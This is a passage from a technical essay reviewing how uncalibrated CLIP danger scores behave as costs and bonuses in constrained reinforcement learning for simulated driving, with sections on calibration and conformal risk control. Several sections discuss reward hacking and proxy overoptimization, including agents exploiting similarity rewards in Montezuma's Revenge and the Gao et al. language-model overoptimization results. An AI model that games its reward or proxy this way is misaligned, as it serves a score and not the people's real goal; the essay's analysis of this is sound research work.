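With the total always above the budget, the multiplier would keep rising, and the task reward would count for less and less. Because the score hardly varies, the car could reduce the total mainly by avoiding contact, and the easiest way to do that is to stand still. The result could be worse if crashes ended the episode, because a crash would add 1 to the total but remove 0.31 for every remaining step. Ignoring the discount, crashing on purpose would then lower the total whenever at least four steps remained.

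Raising the budget to 338 would cancel a constant offset, but this requires knowing the offset precisely. In CLIP runs on the racetrack, the average danger score per training round ranged from 0.607 to 0.629. At a weight of 0.5, that range amounts to 11 units of cost per episode, nearly half the original budget.

In June, Tetteh and Fleming reported a test of adding the danger score to the cost. On the hardest racetrack, a constrained algorithm called CPO had a catastrophe rate of 20% with the added score and 13% without it, or about 12 and 8 of 60 episodes. When they weighted the multiplier update by the score instead, the catastrophe rate on an easier track was 47% for both CPO and PPO, an algorithm that ignores cost. These figures are weak evidence because the September paper doesn't repeat them and lists PPO and CPO among the methods that have no multiplier.

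### In the multiplier

The June paper printed the multiplier update with the CLIP term outside the usual bracket. In the September version, the term is inside it. Leaving out the details of the optimiser, the update is

λ ← max(0, λ + η₁[(J_C − d) + η₂(c̄ − θ)])

where c̄ is the average danger score and θ the reference level. If λ settles at a positive value, the expression in square brackets must be zero, which gives the cost at which training settles:

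J* = d + η₂(θ − c̄)

With η₂ = 0.01, θ = 0.5 and the logged average of 0.624, J* is 25 − 0.0012, so the CLIP term tightens the budget by about a thousandth of one step of contact. In June's printed version the shift would be 0.035, which is still negligible.

Calibrating the score would not have helped. A perfectly calibrated score averaging 1% would loosen the budget by 0.005, because a reference level of 0.5 would be far too high for it. Averaging also discards the order of the frames, so a score that rises before each collision has the same effect as one that rises after it.

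The logs are consistent with the formula. Tetteh and Fleming use an optimiser called Adam, which rescales each update by the size of recent ones. Its first step depends only on the sign of the bracket. For example, two runs began 45 and 150 units over budget, and λ moved from 0.001 to 0.036 in both. A small term can therefore affect the first step only by reversing that sign. Across 8,572 rounds from 189 runs, the CLIP term never exceeded 0.005, while the gap between cost and budget had a median of 15.2. The CLIP term never reversed the sign of a nonzero gap. When Tetteh and Fleming replayed the updates without it, λ changed by at most 0.00036 in any run.

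The June paper described λ as rising noticeably faster with the CLIP term and took this as evidence of anticipation. In September, the average difference in λ between runs with and without the term was at most 0.029 over the rounds that all runs completed, and λ was higher with the term in some pairs of runs and lower in others.

In October, Tetteh and Fleming proved a more general result about averaged scores. Let U be the average total of the score over an episode, and suppose that U = αJ_C + β for every policy. If the method adds the score to the cost with weight b, the constraint J_C + bU ≤ d becomes

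J_C ≤ (d − bβ) / (1 + bα)

provided 1 + bα is positive. This is the original problem with a different budget. A constant score of 0.626 has α = 0 and β = 626, so at b = 0.5 the new budget is −288, which is impossible to meet. If the score is the exact probability of contact at the current step, U equals J_C, and the new budget is 25/1.5, or about 16.7. One could have typed in that number without using CLIP.

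The result only concerns which policy is best under the constraint, so an early warning could still speed up learning. The result also requires the straight-line relationship to hold for every policy, which Tetteh and Fleming did not test for their own score.

### Does a correct ranking suffice?

An uncalibrated score that ranks states correctly is enough to train an agent when the method uses the score only through a threshold, as in the work of Baumli and colleagues. It can also serve as the reward in fixed-length episodes if it is a shifted and stretched version of the correct score and is the only reward. If there is also a task reward, the stretch changes the trade-off between the two rewards.

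Ranking every frame correctly is not enough when training penalizes the sum of the scores over many frames. Suppose a score assigns 0.60 to frames with no chance of contact, 0.61 to frames with a 10% chance and 0.72 to frames with a 50% chance. One policy meets ten frames with a 10% chance each, which gives a total score of 6.10 and an average of 1 contact. Another meets nine frames with no chance and one with a 50% chance, which gives a total score of 6.12 and an average of 0.5 contacts. Training would favor the first policy, even though it leads to twice as many contacts on average.

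| Policy | Frames it meets | Expected contacts | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One at 50%, nine at 0% | 0.5 | 6.12 |
| B | Ten at 10% | 1.0 | 6.10 |

The scores rank every higher-risk frame above every lower-risk one, giving a perfect AUC, but an agent that minimises their sum chooses policy B, which has twice as many contacts.

The score must put whole policies in the right order. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, summarise a result by Skalse and colleagues on "unhackable" rewards. A substitute reward is unhackable if switching to a policy with a higher expected total under the substitute never lowers the expected total under the true reward. Apart from trivial cases, such a substitute must put all policies in the same order as the true reward. That order depends on the scores' numerical values, because policies are ranked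 by expected sums. A budget requires more than the right order, because two scores that order all policies identically can still put different policies within the limit.

### Driving results with and without the score

In September, Tetteh and Fleming mainly compared ordinary constrained training with the same method plus the gated CLIP bonus. The CLIP term in the multiplier was also on but had almost no effect. The table shows the catastrophe rates.

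| Setting | Runs per method | Without CLIP | With CLIP | 95% interval for the change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive Easy | 3 | 14.0% | 32.7% | +5.3 to +35.3 |
| MetaDrive Medium | 5 | 26.0% | 28.0% | −8.8 to +14.0 |
| MetaDrive Hard | 10 | 31.6% | 19.4% | −21.8 to −3.2 |
| Bullet Safety-Gym | 6 | 13.2% | 12.7% | −3.1 to +1.9 |

CLIP was associated with fewer catastrophes on Hard, where nine of ten matched pairs of runs improved, and with more on Easy, where all three pairs got worse. There was no detectable change on Medium or in Bullet. Tetteh and Fleming have not identified the cause of the gain or the loss. Traffic density and map size both increase from Easy to Hard, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

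Tetteh and Fleming repeated the CLIP runs on Hard and got a rate closer to that of the agents without CLIP than to that of the first CLIP batch. On the four random seeds the two batches shared, the rates differed by 11.5 points, almost as much as the reported effect of 12.2 points.

In June, Tetteh and Fleming had reported the opposite pattern, with a drop from 41% to 26% on Medium and almost no change on Hard, from 33% to 31%. They attributed the lack of improvement on Hard partly to unstable multipliers. By September, Hard showed a gain and Medium no longer did. The trained agents, the number of episodes and the test procedure had all changed, so we can't say which change was responsible. But the explanations given in June, including the one about merging cars, were for results that no longer held in September.

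### A constant in place of the gate

If the gain on Hard came from CLIP recognising danger, it should shrink when the gate stops responding to the picture. Tetteh and Fleming tested this in October with four groups of agents that shared all other settings. They evaluated each run on 200 episodes.

| Gate | Runs | Catastrophe rate | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No CLIP signal | 10 | 0.281 | 142 |
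| Real gate | 10 | 0.192 | 103 |
| Constant at 0.850 | 15 | 0.176 | 91 |
| Replayed from another episode | 15 | 0.210 | 110 |

The constant is the gate's average over 600 episodes driven by agents trained without CLIP. The replayed gate varies over time as smoothly as a real one, but is unrelated to the car's current view.

The comparison chosen in advance was between the constant and no signal. The catastrophe rate was 0.106 lower with the constant (p = 0.036). That is below the minimum detectable effect of 0.133, the smallest true difference the experiment could reliably find. When a true effect is smaller than this minimum, the experiments that happen to detect it tend to overestimate it, so the size of the reduction is uncertain.

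The constant and the real gate differed by 0.016 (p = 0.71). This doesn't prove that they are equally good, since the experiment could easily miss a much larger difference. Comparisons involving the replayed gate were also inconclusive (p ≥ 0.11). Agents with a constant gate had a lower catastrophe rate too, so a lower rate is no evidence that the gate recognises danger. No group came close to meeting the constraint, as even the lowest average cost, 91, is more than three times the budget.

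Tetteh and Fleming go slightly too far in concluding that the gain can arise without visual information from the current frame. As they describe it, the control fixes only the gate, and the bonus also contains the similarity to the safe sentences, which CLIP still computes from that frame. This probably matters little, because rescaled similarities tend to be almost constant.

An effect from a nearly constant bonus is surprising, because an offset doesn't change the best policy when episodes have a fixed length. Perhaps some MetaDrive episodes end early, in which case the offset could change the best policy. The agents are also far from the best policy after a million steps, and an offset can affect how they learn, because the network that predicts future reward has to learn the offset first. The effect could also be due to chance.

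Passive driving may explain part of the gain. In the September test on Hard, 28.6% of episodes with CLIP had no cost and a return below 20, compared with 5.2% without it. Most of those episodes came from two of the ten runs.

### How the early gains were misread

The June paper's main claim was that, on the hardest racetrack, only its full method combined "substantive return" with a cost within budget. That return included the CLIP bonus, which Tetteh and Fleming separated from the rest of the return in September.

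| Method | Logged return | CLIP bonus | Return from the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO, one softmax over all sentences | 21.6 | 21.3 | 0.34 |
| CPO, separate safe and danger scores | 63.9 | 63.6 | 0.24 |
| CLIP in reward and multiplier, no gate | 63.8 | 63.5 | 0.33 |
| Constrained training without CLIP | 0.7 | 0 | 0.74 |

In nine runs without a gate, the bonus made up 99.1% to 99.8% of the logged return. A return of about 64 is a weight of 0.1 times a safe score of about 0.64 times 1,000 steps, and a parked car would earn about as much. When the logged return rose from 21.6 to 63.9 between two methods, both earned almost the same from the track, and the returns differed because the softmax produced smaller numbers. In June, Tetteh and Fleming had called that rise the largest gain from any change in how they represented the score. The full method had a logged return of 31.8, but it scored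 0.06 when evaluated without the bonus, where reaching a single goal is worth 10.

Here the uncalibrated score misled the researchers more than the agent, because a constant offset makes every policy look successful on a plot of total return.

The second problem was that the MetaDrive test scenarios came from the training set. The simulator divides the requested scenario number by the size of its scenario pool and uses the remainder. With a pool of 100, requests for scenarios 10,000 to 10,019 returned scenarios 0 to 19. The June paper reported this and presented enlarging the pool to 10,000 as a fix. But 10,000 divided by 10,000 also leaves a remainder of 0, so the same requests still returned scenarios 0 to 19. The June results described as held-out therefore came from training scenarios. Both methods had the same advantage, so the comparison between them is less affected than the absolute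 rates, but neither the June nor the September results show how the agents would drive on new roads.

MetaDrive also generated new traffic at every reset, even when the road was the same. Two test drives with the same agent on the same road differed at all 1,000 steps. In September, Tetteh and Fleming held the traffic fixed during testing and started a fresh simulator for each episode.

On the racetrack, no car completed the first stage, and low cost partly reflected how little the cars moved. Across six methods, average cost had a correlation of 0.98 with distance travelled, mostly because two methods drove much further and collided much more. Distance doesn't fully explain cost, since the other four methods drove similar distances but their costs differed by a factor of 2.5.

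The choice of baseline could reverse the result. On the same 20 test scenarios, the full method had a catastrophe rate of 8.0%, while ordinary constrained training had 18.3% with one set of training settings and 2.5% with another. The second set matched the full method's settings more closely, but its result comes from only two runs.

### Rewards for the wrong behaviour

The gate and the offset are specific to one method, but similarity rewards have also failed elsewhere. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024), Huang, Liu and colleagues, a different team from the one behind VLM-RL, trained agents to follow written instructions in three games with rare rewards. The agents received extra reward when the embedding of their behaviour had a high cosine similarity to that of the instruction. These agents often did worse than agents that received only a bonus for exploring new situations.

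Huang and colleagues looked for false positives, which reward behaviour that does not fulfil the instruction, and false negatives, which fail to reward behaviour that does. To find false positives, they took matching pairs of behaviour and instruction and broke the match by reversing the recording, negating the instruction, swapping the order of two tasks or cutting one off. The mismatched pairs still received high scores. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game, agents exploited this by repeating the easiest actions that earned a reward, such as moving in a certain direction. The scoring models had been fine-tuned on expert play, so the errors were not simply due to unfamiliar images.

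Their theory of why false positives do more harm treats the extra reward as an estimate of how close the agent is to its goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.13 now if it is 200 steps away and 0.61 if it is 50 steps away. If the score wrongly indicates that a subtask is complete, the agent may value a state at 0.61 that is really worth 0.13, and keep returning there. A false negative makes a good state look ordinary, which leaves the agent no worse off than without the extra reward. They prove that overestimates can raise an upper limit on the agent's shortfall, while underestimates do not. A higher upper limit doesn't necessarily mean a larger shortfall in practice, but they also trained agents with artificial rewards that made only one kind of error, and the agents' final scores fell further with false positives.

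For a bonus based on safe sentences, a false positive is a dangerous frame that still earns the bonus. These are the norm on the hardest racetrack, where the default gate passes 62% of the bonus on a typical frame with contact and 75% on one without. But the difference is worth about 0.008 per step, so it does little to discourage or encourage contact. For a danger cost, the equivalent error is a missed hazard, though false alarms also do harm because each one uses up part of the budget.

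### Optimising an imperfect score

A score can be reasonably accurate on ordinary behaviour and still fail once an agent has spent a million steps looking for ways to raise it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in language models. They used one large reward model as the "gold" standard in place of human judges, trained smaller proxy models on its judgements, and optimised against the proxies. Let K be the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimised model's behaviour has moved from its starting point, and let x = √K. When they took the best of many sampled answers according to the proxy, the gold reward followed the curve

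R = x(α − βx)

with α and β fitted to the data. The gold reward rises at first, peaks at x = α/(2β), and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning it follows a similar rise and fall. The coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, so the peak was predictable.

Aouad and colleagues added the amount of training data. In their theory and experiments, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

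√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation brings no benefit and risks making things worse. The logarithm also makes data a slow remedy. Going from 300,000 comparisons, their largest dataset, to 600,000 would raise the limit by less than 3%. The formula fitted their experiments closely, with proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and a gold model of 70 billion.

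The numbers don't apply to driving, because a frozen CLIP model has learned from captions instead of comparisons, and the theory describes a choice among separate answers, not a long sequence of actions. The usual precaution of keeping the policy close to its starting point is also less useful for driving. A language model can stay close because it already behaves sensibly, but a driving agent that starts from random actions has to move far away to drive at all. Aouad and colleagues also cite work in which pessimistic estimates, or several reward models used together, reduced the harm.

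In the racetrack runs without a gate, agents are very unlikely to have over-optimised the score, because they had little room to raise it. All the methods with separate scores ended with nearly the same average logged return, between 63.7 and 64.3. The adjusted gate left more room because it rewards unusually high or low margins. Across five runs with this gate on the hardest track, the logged return ranged from 15.8 to 52.5, although almost none of it came from driving. A full bonus would be about 63.5, so the average gate value must have ranged from roughly 0.25 to 0.83. The highest value may mean that one car learned to seek out views with unusual CLIP scores, but Tetteh and Fleming fitted the gate separately for each run and did not log its values, so the fit could also be responsible.

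## What would turn the score into a usable probability?

Fitting a temperature on photographs and correcting for the base rate both leave a driving score poorly calibrated, because neither uses data on how often contact follows frames with a given score. Most of the methods below do. The methods differ in how many labelled frames they need and what they guarantee.

| Approach | What it needs | What it gives, if its assumptions hold |
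|---|---|---|
| Median-and-spread rule | 500 unlabelled frames | A scale for the confidence gate, but no probability |
| Platt scaling | Labelled frames, perhaps 100 of them dangerous | A probability |
| Isotonic regression | More labelled frames | A probability, without assuming a particular curve |
| Conformal methods | Labelled frames that resemble the later ones | A limit on the share of dangers missed |
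| A trained predictor | Often tens of thousands of labelled examples | A probability that can take speed into account |
| A generative model's rating | A written question | A rating that still needs fitting to outcomes |

### Fitting a curve to labelled frames

Platt scaling turns a score into a probability with a logistic curve. For the margin m, the curve is

P(danger | m) = 1 / (1 + exp(A·m + B))

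Fitting means choosing the slope A and the intercept B that minimise the log loss on frames with known outcomes. Tetteh and Fleming used a logistic model of the same form but did not fit its parameters to outcomes. Fitting would also have determined the sign of A, which is positive if danger becomes rarer as the margin grows.

Isotonic regression finds the step function that best fits the outcomes without ever falling as the frames look more dangerous. It does not assume a logistic shape. Suppose 400 frames fall into four groups of 100, with one score per group, and the contact rates from the safest-looking group to the most dangerous-looking are 1%, 3%, 2% and 8%. Isotonic regression merges the middle two groups and gives 1%, 2.5%, 2.5% and 8%.

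The choice between Platt scaling and isotonic regression depends mainly on the number of labeled examples. According to *Calibration Meets Reality* (2025), Platt scaling may need fewer examples if the true relationship is logistic but can be biased if it isn't, while isotonic regression tends to overfit small sets. *Calibration Strategies for Robust Causal Estimation* (2025) reports that isotonic regression has a calibration guarantee for any data distribution, which Platt scaling lacks. It also cites a finding by Kumar and colleagues that Platt scaling often looks better calibrated than it is. This can happen because tests usually group probabilities into bins, where errors in opposite directions can cancel.

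Both methods assume that danger either only rises or only falls as the score rises. That is doubtful on the FormulaOne-L2 racetrack, where the adjusted gate ranked contact frames better than the margin itself did. The gate treats unusually high and unusually low margins alike.

Neither method can make a weak score informative. In the contact test on L2, the reversed margin had an AUC of only about 0.66. If the margins of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, Platt scaling would give the typical contact frame a 1.3% probability of contact and the typical contact-free frame 0.9%, both close to the base rate of 1.08%.

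### What the labels cost

At a base rate of 1%, finding 100 dangerous frames means labeling about 10,000. That is probably enough to fit the two parameters of Platt scaling, but not to check the probabilities it gives the highest-scoring frames. If 10 of the 100 highest-scoring frames are dangerous, the measured rate of 10% has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be 5% or 15%.

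Many dangerous frames may also come from the same collision. Tetteh and Fleming counted 130 separate contacts in 180 episodes in their October audit. At that rate, it takes about 138,000 frames to collect 100 separate collisions.

A simulator generates these labels automatically because it registers contact at every step, but people have to label real footage. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) reports that labelling over 10,000 images from a small physical car took roughly 5 to 10 hours.

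Keeping every dangerous frame but only some of the safe ones saves work, but it inflates the fitted odds of danger. If only 1 safe frame in 99 is kept, the odds come out 99 times too high and need correcting for the true base rate. This correction is a constant shift in log odds but not in probability, so Platt scaling cannot always make it by itself. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) proves that when the input is a model's probability, Platt scaling cannot properly calibrate even a perfect base model.

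The median-and-spread rule in Tetteh and Fleming's September paper does not use outcomes, although the simulator had recorded them. Fitting a curve to the outcomes from the same 500 frames would not have been enough, because those frames came from a car acting at random. Such a car hits barriers far more often than a trained one, so the curve would greatly overstate the trained car's risk.

### Conformal prediction and risk control

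Conformal prediction produces a set of possible answers instead of a probability. The user picks an acceptable error rate α, and the set then contains the correct answer at least 1 − α of the time, however poor the model is. Silva-Rodríguez, Ben Ayed and Dolz (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models*, applied it to CLIP. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Collect n labelled images that played no part in training.
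2. For each one, compute how badly the model did, for example 1 minus the probability it gave to the correct label.
3. Sort these n values and take the k-th smallest as a threshold, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.
4. For a new image, include every label whose value is no higher than the threshold.

The guarantee is an average over all images, so when danger is rare, a method can meet it and still miss every dangerous one. Label-conditional conformal prediction avoids this by setting separate thresholds for safe and dangerous frames. With 100 dangerous frames and α = 10%, k is 91, so the threshold catches at least 91 of them. Limiting missed dangers to 1% requires at least 99 dangerous frames, which again means about 10,000 labels.

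Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the idea from wrong answers to other losses. For a danger alarm, the loss could be the share of an episode's dangerous frames that the alarm misses. Let λ be the alarm's sensitivity, R(λ) the average loss over n labelled episodes, and B the largest possible loss. One chooses the smallest λ for which

n/(n + 1) · R(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

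With 100 episodes, B = 1 and α = 10%, the alarm's average miss rate over the labelled episodes must be at most 9.1%. The expected loss in the next episode is then at most 10%. Using whole episodes avoids treating neighbouring frames as independent. The guarantee requires that the loss never increase as λ rises. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected loss can otherwise come arbitrarily close to B.

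A limit on missed dangers doesn't limit false alarms. Even if a score is unrelated to danger, an alarm based on it can meet a 10% limit on missed dangers by going off on about 90% of all frames.

*Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Marques, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off in the CARLA driving simulator. The researchers drew a car's planned path on a camera image and asked two generative models, Qwen3-VL-8B and Cosmos-Reason2-8B, whether the path was safe. A path counted as unsafe if following it for 2.5 seconds caused a collision.

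The method fits a logistic classifier to the model's internal state just before it answers. It then sets separate conformal thresholds for safe and unsafe paths, giving more weight to labelled scenes that resemble the current one. It used about 25,000 labelled frames, 3,471 of them unsafe, with a target of flagging 90% of unsafe paths.

| Method | Qwen: unsafe paths flagged | Qwen: false alarms | Cosmos: unsafe paths flagged | Cosmos: false alarms |
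|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own answer | 4.6% | 0.3% | 39.1% | 1.9% |
| Conformal, one final threshold for both labels | 70.9% | 15.4% | 66.7% | 11.9% |
| Conformal, using answer probabilities | 99.2% | 95.6% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| Full method | 89.6% | 51.8% | 88.4% | 44.5% |

The full method came close to its target, but it raised an alarm on about half of the safe paths. In the test data, where 16% of paths were unsafe, about one in four Qwen alarms was real. If 1% of paths were unsafe and the detection and false alarm rates stayed the same, fewer than one in fifty alarms would be real.

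### When the policy changes the data

Conformal guarantees require exchangeability, which informally means that the distribution stays the same across time and places of use (*High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, 2026).

A good average can hide failures on individual classes. Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, set thresholds for CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP on ImageNet photographs, aiming for the set of predicted labels to include the correct one 90% of the time. On sketches of the same kinds of object, the set still included the correct label about 86% of the time. But the rate was below 70% for 10% to 12% of the classes, and zero for the worst class.

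Separate thresholds for each class did not help, because the thresholds learned from photographs were nearly unrelated to those the sketches needed. Of the repairs tested, only labelled sketches substantially helped the worst class, raising it to 75%. A danger alarm could have the same problem, with danger as the class it detects worst.

Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues warn that adapting CLIP on the same labelled images used to set the threshold breaks exchangeability.

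A learning agent breaks it by design, since each change in its driving changes the frames it meets. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, explain that existing methods can handle a fixed new policy by reweighting the old data. Using the resulting prediction sets to choose the next policy voids the guarantee, because the choice depends on the same data. The reweighting multiplies each recorded loss by

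(probability of the action under the new policy) / (probability under the old policy)

Their method starts from a policy known to be safe. Data from that policy determine how large this ratio may become, and so how far the new policy may depart from the safe one. They tested the method on tasks such as designing biological molecules.

Driving is harder, because each action affects all later frames and the ratios multiply over an episode. If every action is just 1% more likely under the new policy, the ratio after 1,000 steps is about 21,000. Large ratios may require more labelled data, according to *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026), and capping them generally introduces bias. A car that starts with random actions also has no safe initial policy. A simpler approach is to pause training at intervals, record new episodes with the current policy and refit the threshold,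 although the guarantee then covers only that policy.

### Predictors trained on outcomes

One can also train a network to predict danger directly, without captions. Mao, Sobolewski and Ruchkin (2024), in *How Safe Am I Given What I See?*, did this for a simulated racing car and for a cart balancing a pole. Their networks estimate

P(safe k steps from now | the last m images)

A sequence of images shows speed and direction, which a single frame scored by CLIP does not. For the racing car, "safe" meant being on the track, and the training set had 240,000 samples. Several calibration methods were then tried on separate data, and the one with the lowest error was kept. For the racing car, that was isotonic regression.

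The 2025 paper added newer networks and the small physical car, which counted as "safe" if it stayed in the right-hand lane. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) of a simple image network.

| System | Steps ahead | ECE before calibration | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated racing car | 60 | 7.2% | 0.8% |
| Simulated racing car | 180 | 13.9% | 0.9% |
| Physical car | 30 | 6.6% | 2.9% |
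| Physical car | 90 | 28.0% | 7.5% |

Some of the figures for the cart cannot be right. The square of the ECE can never exceed the Brier score for the same predictions, yet the paper gives this network an ECE of 74% and a Brier score of 0.19 at 30 steps.

Mao and colleagues also used conformal prediction to put an upper limit on the calibration error in each bin. The limits held about 96% of the time in simulation and 98.5% on the physical car, against a target of 95%. But the average limit for the racing car was 9 percentage points, so an estimated 1% risk could be anywhere from 0 to 10%.

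The results also don't show how well these predictors handle rare events, because Mao and colleagues (2024) resampled the training and test data so that half the cases were unsafe. They also calibrated and tested on the same controllers, so the results may not carry over to a learning agent, whose policy keeps changing.

Other researchers have frozen a vision-language model and trained only small additions to it. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) does this with X-CLIP, a version of CLIP for video. The additions output a collision probability and are trained on labelled driving clips with a cross-entropy loss. If collisions are more common in those clips than on the road, the probability still needs correcting for the base rate.

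Zhang and Guo (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, showed that contrastive training can produce a risk probability if the comparison is between the right groups. Their classifier compares moments from episodes that ended in an unsafe state with moments from all episodes. If r is the probability that a moment leads to an unsafe state, the ideal output is

F = r / (1 + r), so r = F / (1 − F)

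An output of F = 0.2 therefore means a risk of F / (1 − F) = 25%. This formula holds only if training weights the unsafe moments by how common they are. If training used equal numbers from both groups and the base rate were 1%, F / (1 − F) would be 100 times the true risk. CLIP's score similarly lacks the base rate.

Zhang and Guo subtract a multiple of r from the reward and end an episode early when r passes a threshold. Ending it early may prevent an accident, but then nobody finds out whether the prediction was right.

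Some methods do without unsafe examples by giving up on probability. Chen, Dominguez-Kuhne and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields*, used seven short videos of a person safely moving objects around a table. From these they learned how far people keep one object from another, such as a cup from a stove. They combined the distances with a language model's risk ratings, on a scale of 1 to 5, for pairs of objects. By Bayes' rule,

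P(safe | closer than d) = P(closer than d | safe) · P(safe) / P(closer than d)

with every term depending on the two objects. The denominator covers unsafe situations too, so safe videos cannot supply it, and Chen and colleagues leave it out. They state that the absolute value of the resulting risk has no physical meaning. It can still help a robot choose the less risky of two paths, but it can't be added up and compared with a budget of expected collisions.

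### Generative models as danger raters

One can get a danger estimate from a generative vision-language model by comparing the probabilities it assigns to "yes" and "no" as the next word, or by asking it to write down a danger level. Neither estimate is automatically calibrated. On racetrack frames, Qwen2-VL's yes-or-no scores rose less consistently before contact than a large CLIP model's scores did.

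The CARLA results also suggest that answer probabilities leave out useful information. When the conformal method used these probabilities, it raised an alarm on nearly every safe path. A classifier fitted to the same models' internal states roughly halved the false alarms, but the share of unsafe paths it flagged was about ten percentage points lower.

In *Can Vision-Language Models Assess Proxemic Risk from Egocentric Robot Images?*, Rudas and Kuzmenko (2026) labelled each of 1,243 images from a mobile robot's camera with one of four danger levels, based on how close people were. They then had three open models with 2 to 4 billion parameters write a danger level for each image. Overall, each model did about as well as random guessing. Qwen2.5-VL recognised 40% of the high-danger images, compared with 3% for InternVL3.5 and 2% for SmolVLM2.

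Prompt wording mattered here too. On average, the models found 12% of the high-danger images with a short prompt and 32% with a longer one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. A fine-tuned Qwen model with the longer prompt found the most, 79%, but with very low precision.

Rudas and Kuzmenko also asked each model to draw a box around the person. The boxes were no more accurate when the model rated the danger level correctly than when it rated it incorrectly, so a correct rating did not show that the model had located the person who posed the risk.

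Research on confidence in newer models supports the same conclusion. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) found that small open models' internal word probabilities detected wrong answers with an AUC of up to 0.99, while their stated confidence did no better than chance. Training can improve stated confidence, and *VL-Calibration* (2026) trained Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 on 12,000 visual reasoning problems to do this. But *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) found that this training lowered Qwen3-VL's ECE without making its confidence depend more on what it had seen or how it had reasoned.

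These three papers measure whether an answer is correct, not how often a scene leads to a collision. The models tested are small and open, so larger ones may do better. But someone would still have to compare even a much better rating with outcomes before using it as a probability.

### Tests to run before training

Anyone who wants to train an agent on such a score can first check it on recorded drives, which should come from policies that never received the score. Tetteh and Fleming found that computing CLIP in half precision reduced the similarities to about 17 distinct values, so they used full precision. Their September system recorded zeros at the start of an episode when it scored only every fourth frame, and a calibration curve should leave out those zeros.

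1. Plot a reliability curve for the highest scores. Take the frames with the highest stated probabilities and count how many were followed by contact within the chosen number of steps. Measuring a true rate of 20% to within 5 points takes about 250 independent frames. Only these frames need labels for this check, but finding missed dangers also takes a random sample of the others. The curve needs repeating as the policy changes.

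2. Test the lead time. Count only contact that comes after the frame. In Tetteh and Fleming's system, CLIP scores the picture taken after each step, so the picture may already show the contact recorded for that step. The score should also beat a trivial predictor, such as the number of steps since the start.

3. Change the captions and the camera. Similarity to danger captions should rise before contact, and similarity to captions about unrelated scenes should not. Reversing a caption's meaning should change its score. On the racetrack, scores for the safe captions and their negated versions had a correlation of 0.95 within episodes. The score also has to pass with every camera that will supply its images.

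4. Run a constant-score control. This takes some training, so it comes last. Train one group of agents with the real score, one with a constant equal to its average, and one with neither. The constant should replace everything that CLIP contributes, including the similarity inside the bonus, not just the gate. Small trials will miss modest effects. To reliably detect a difference half as large as Tetteh and Fleming's trial could, one would need about four times as many runs. If the real score does no better than the constant in a large enough trial, there is no evidence that its response to the images helps the agent drive more safely.
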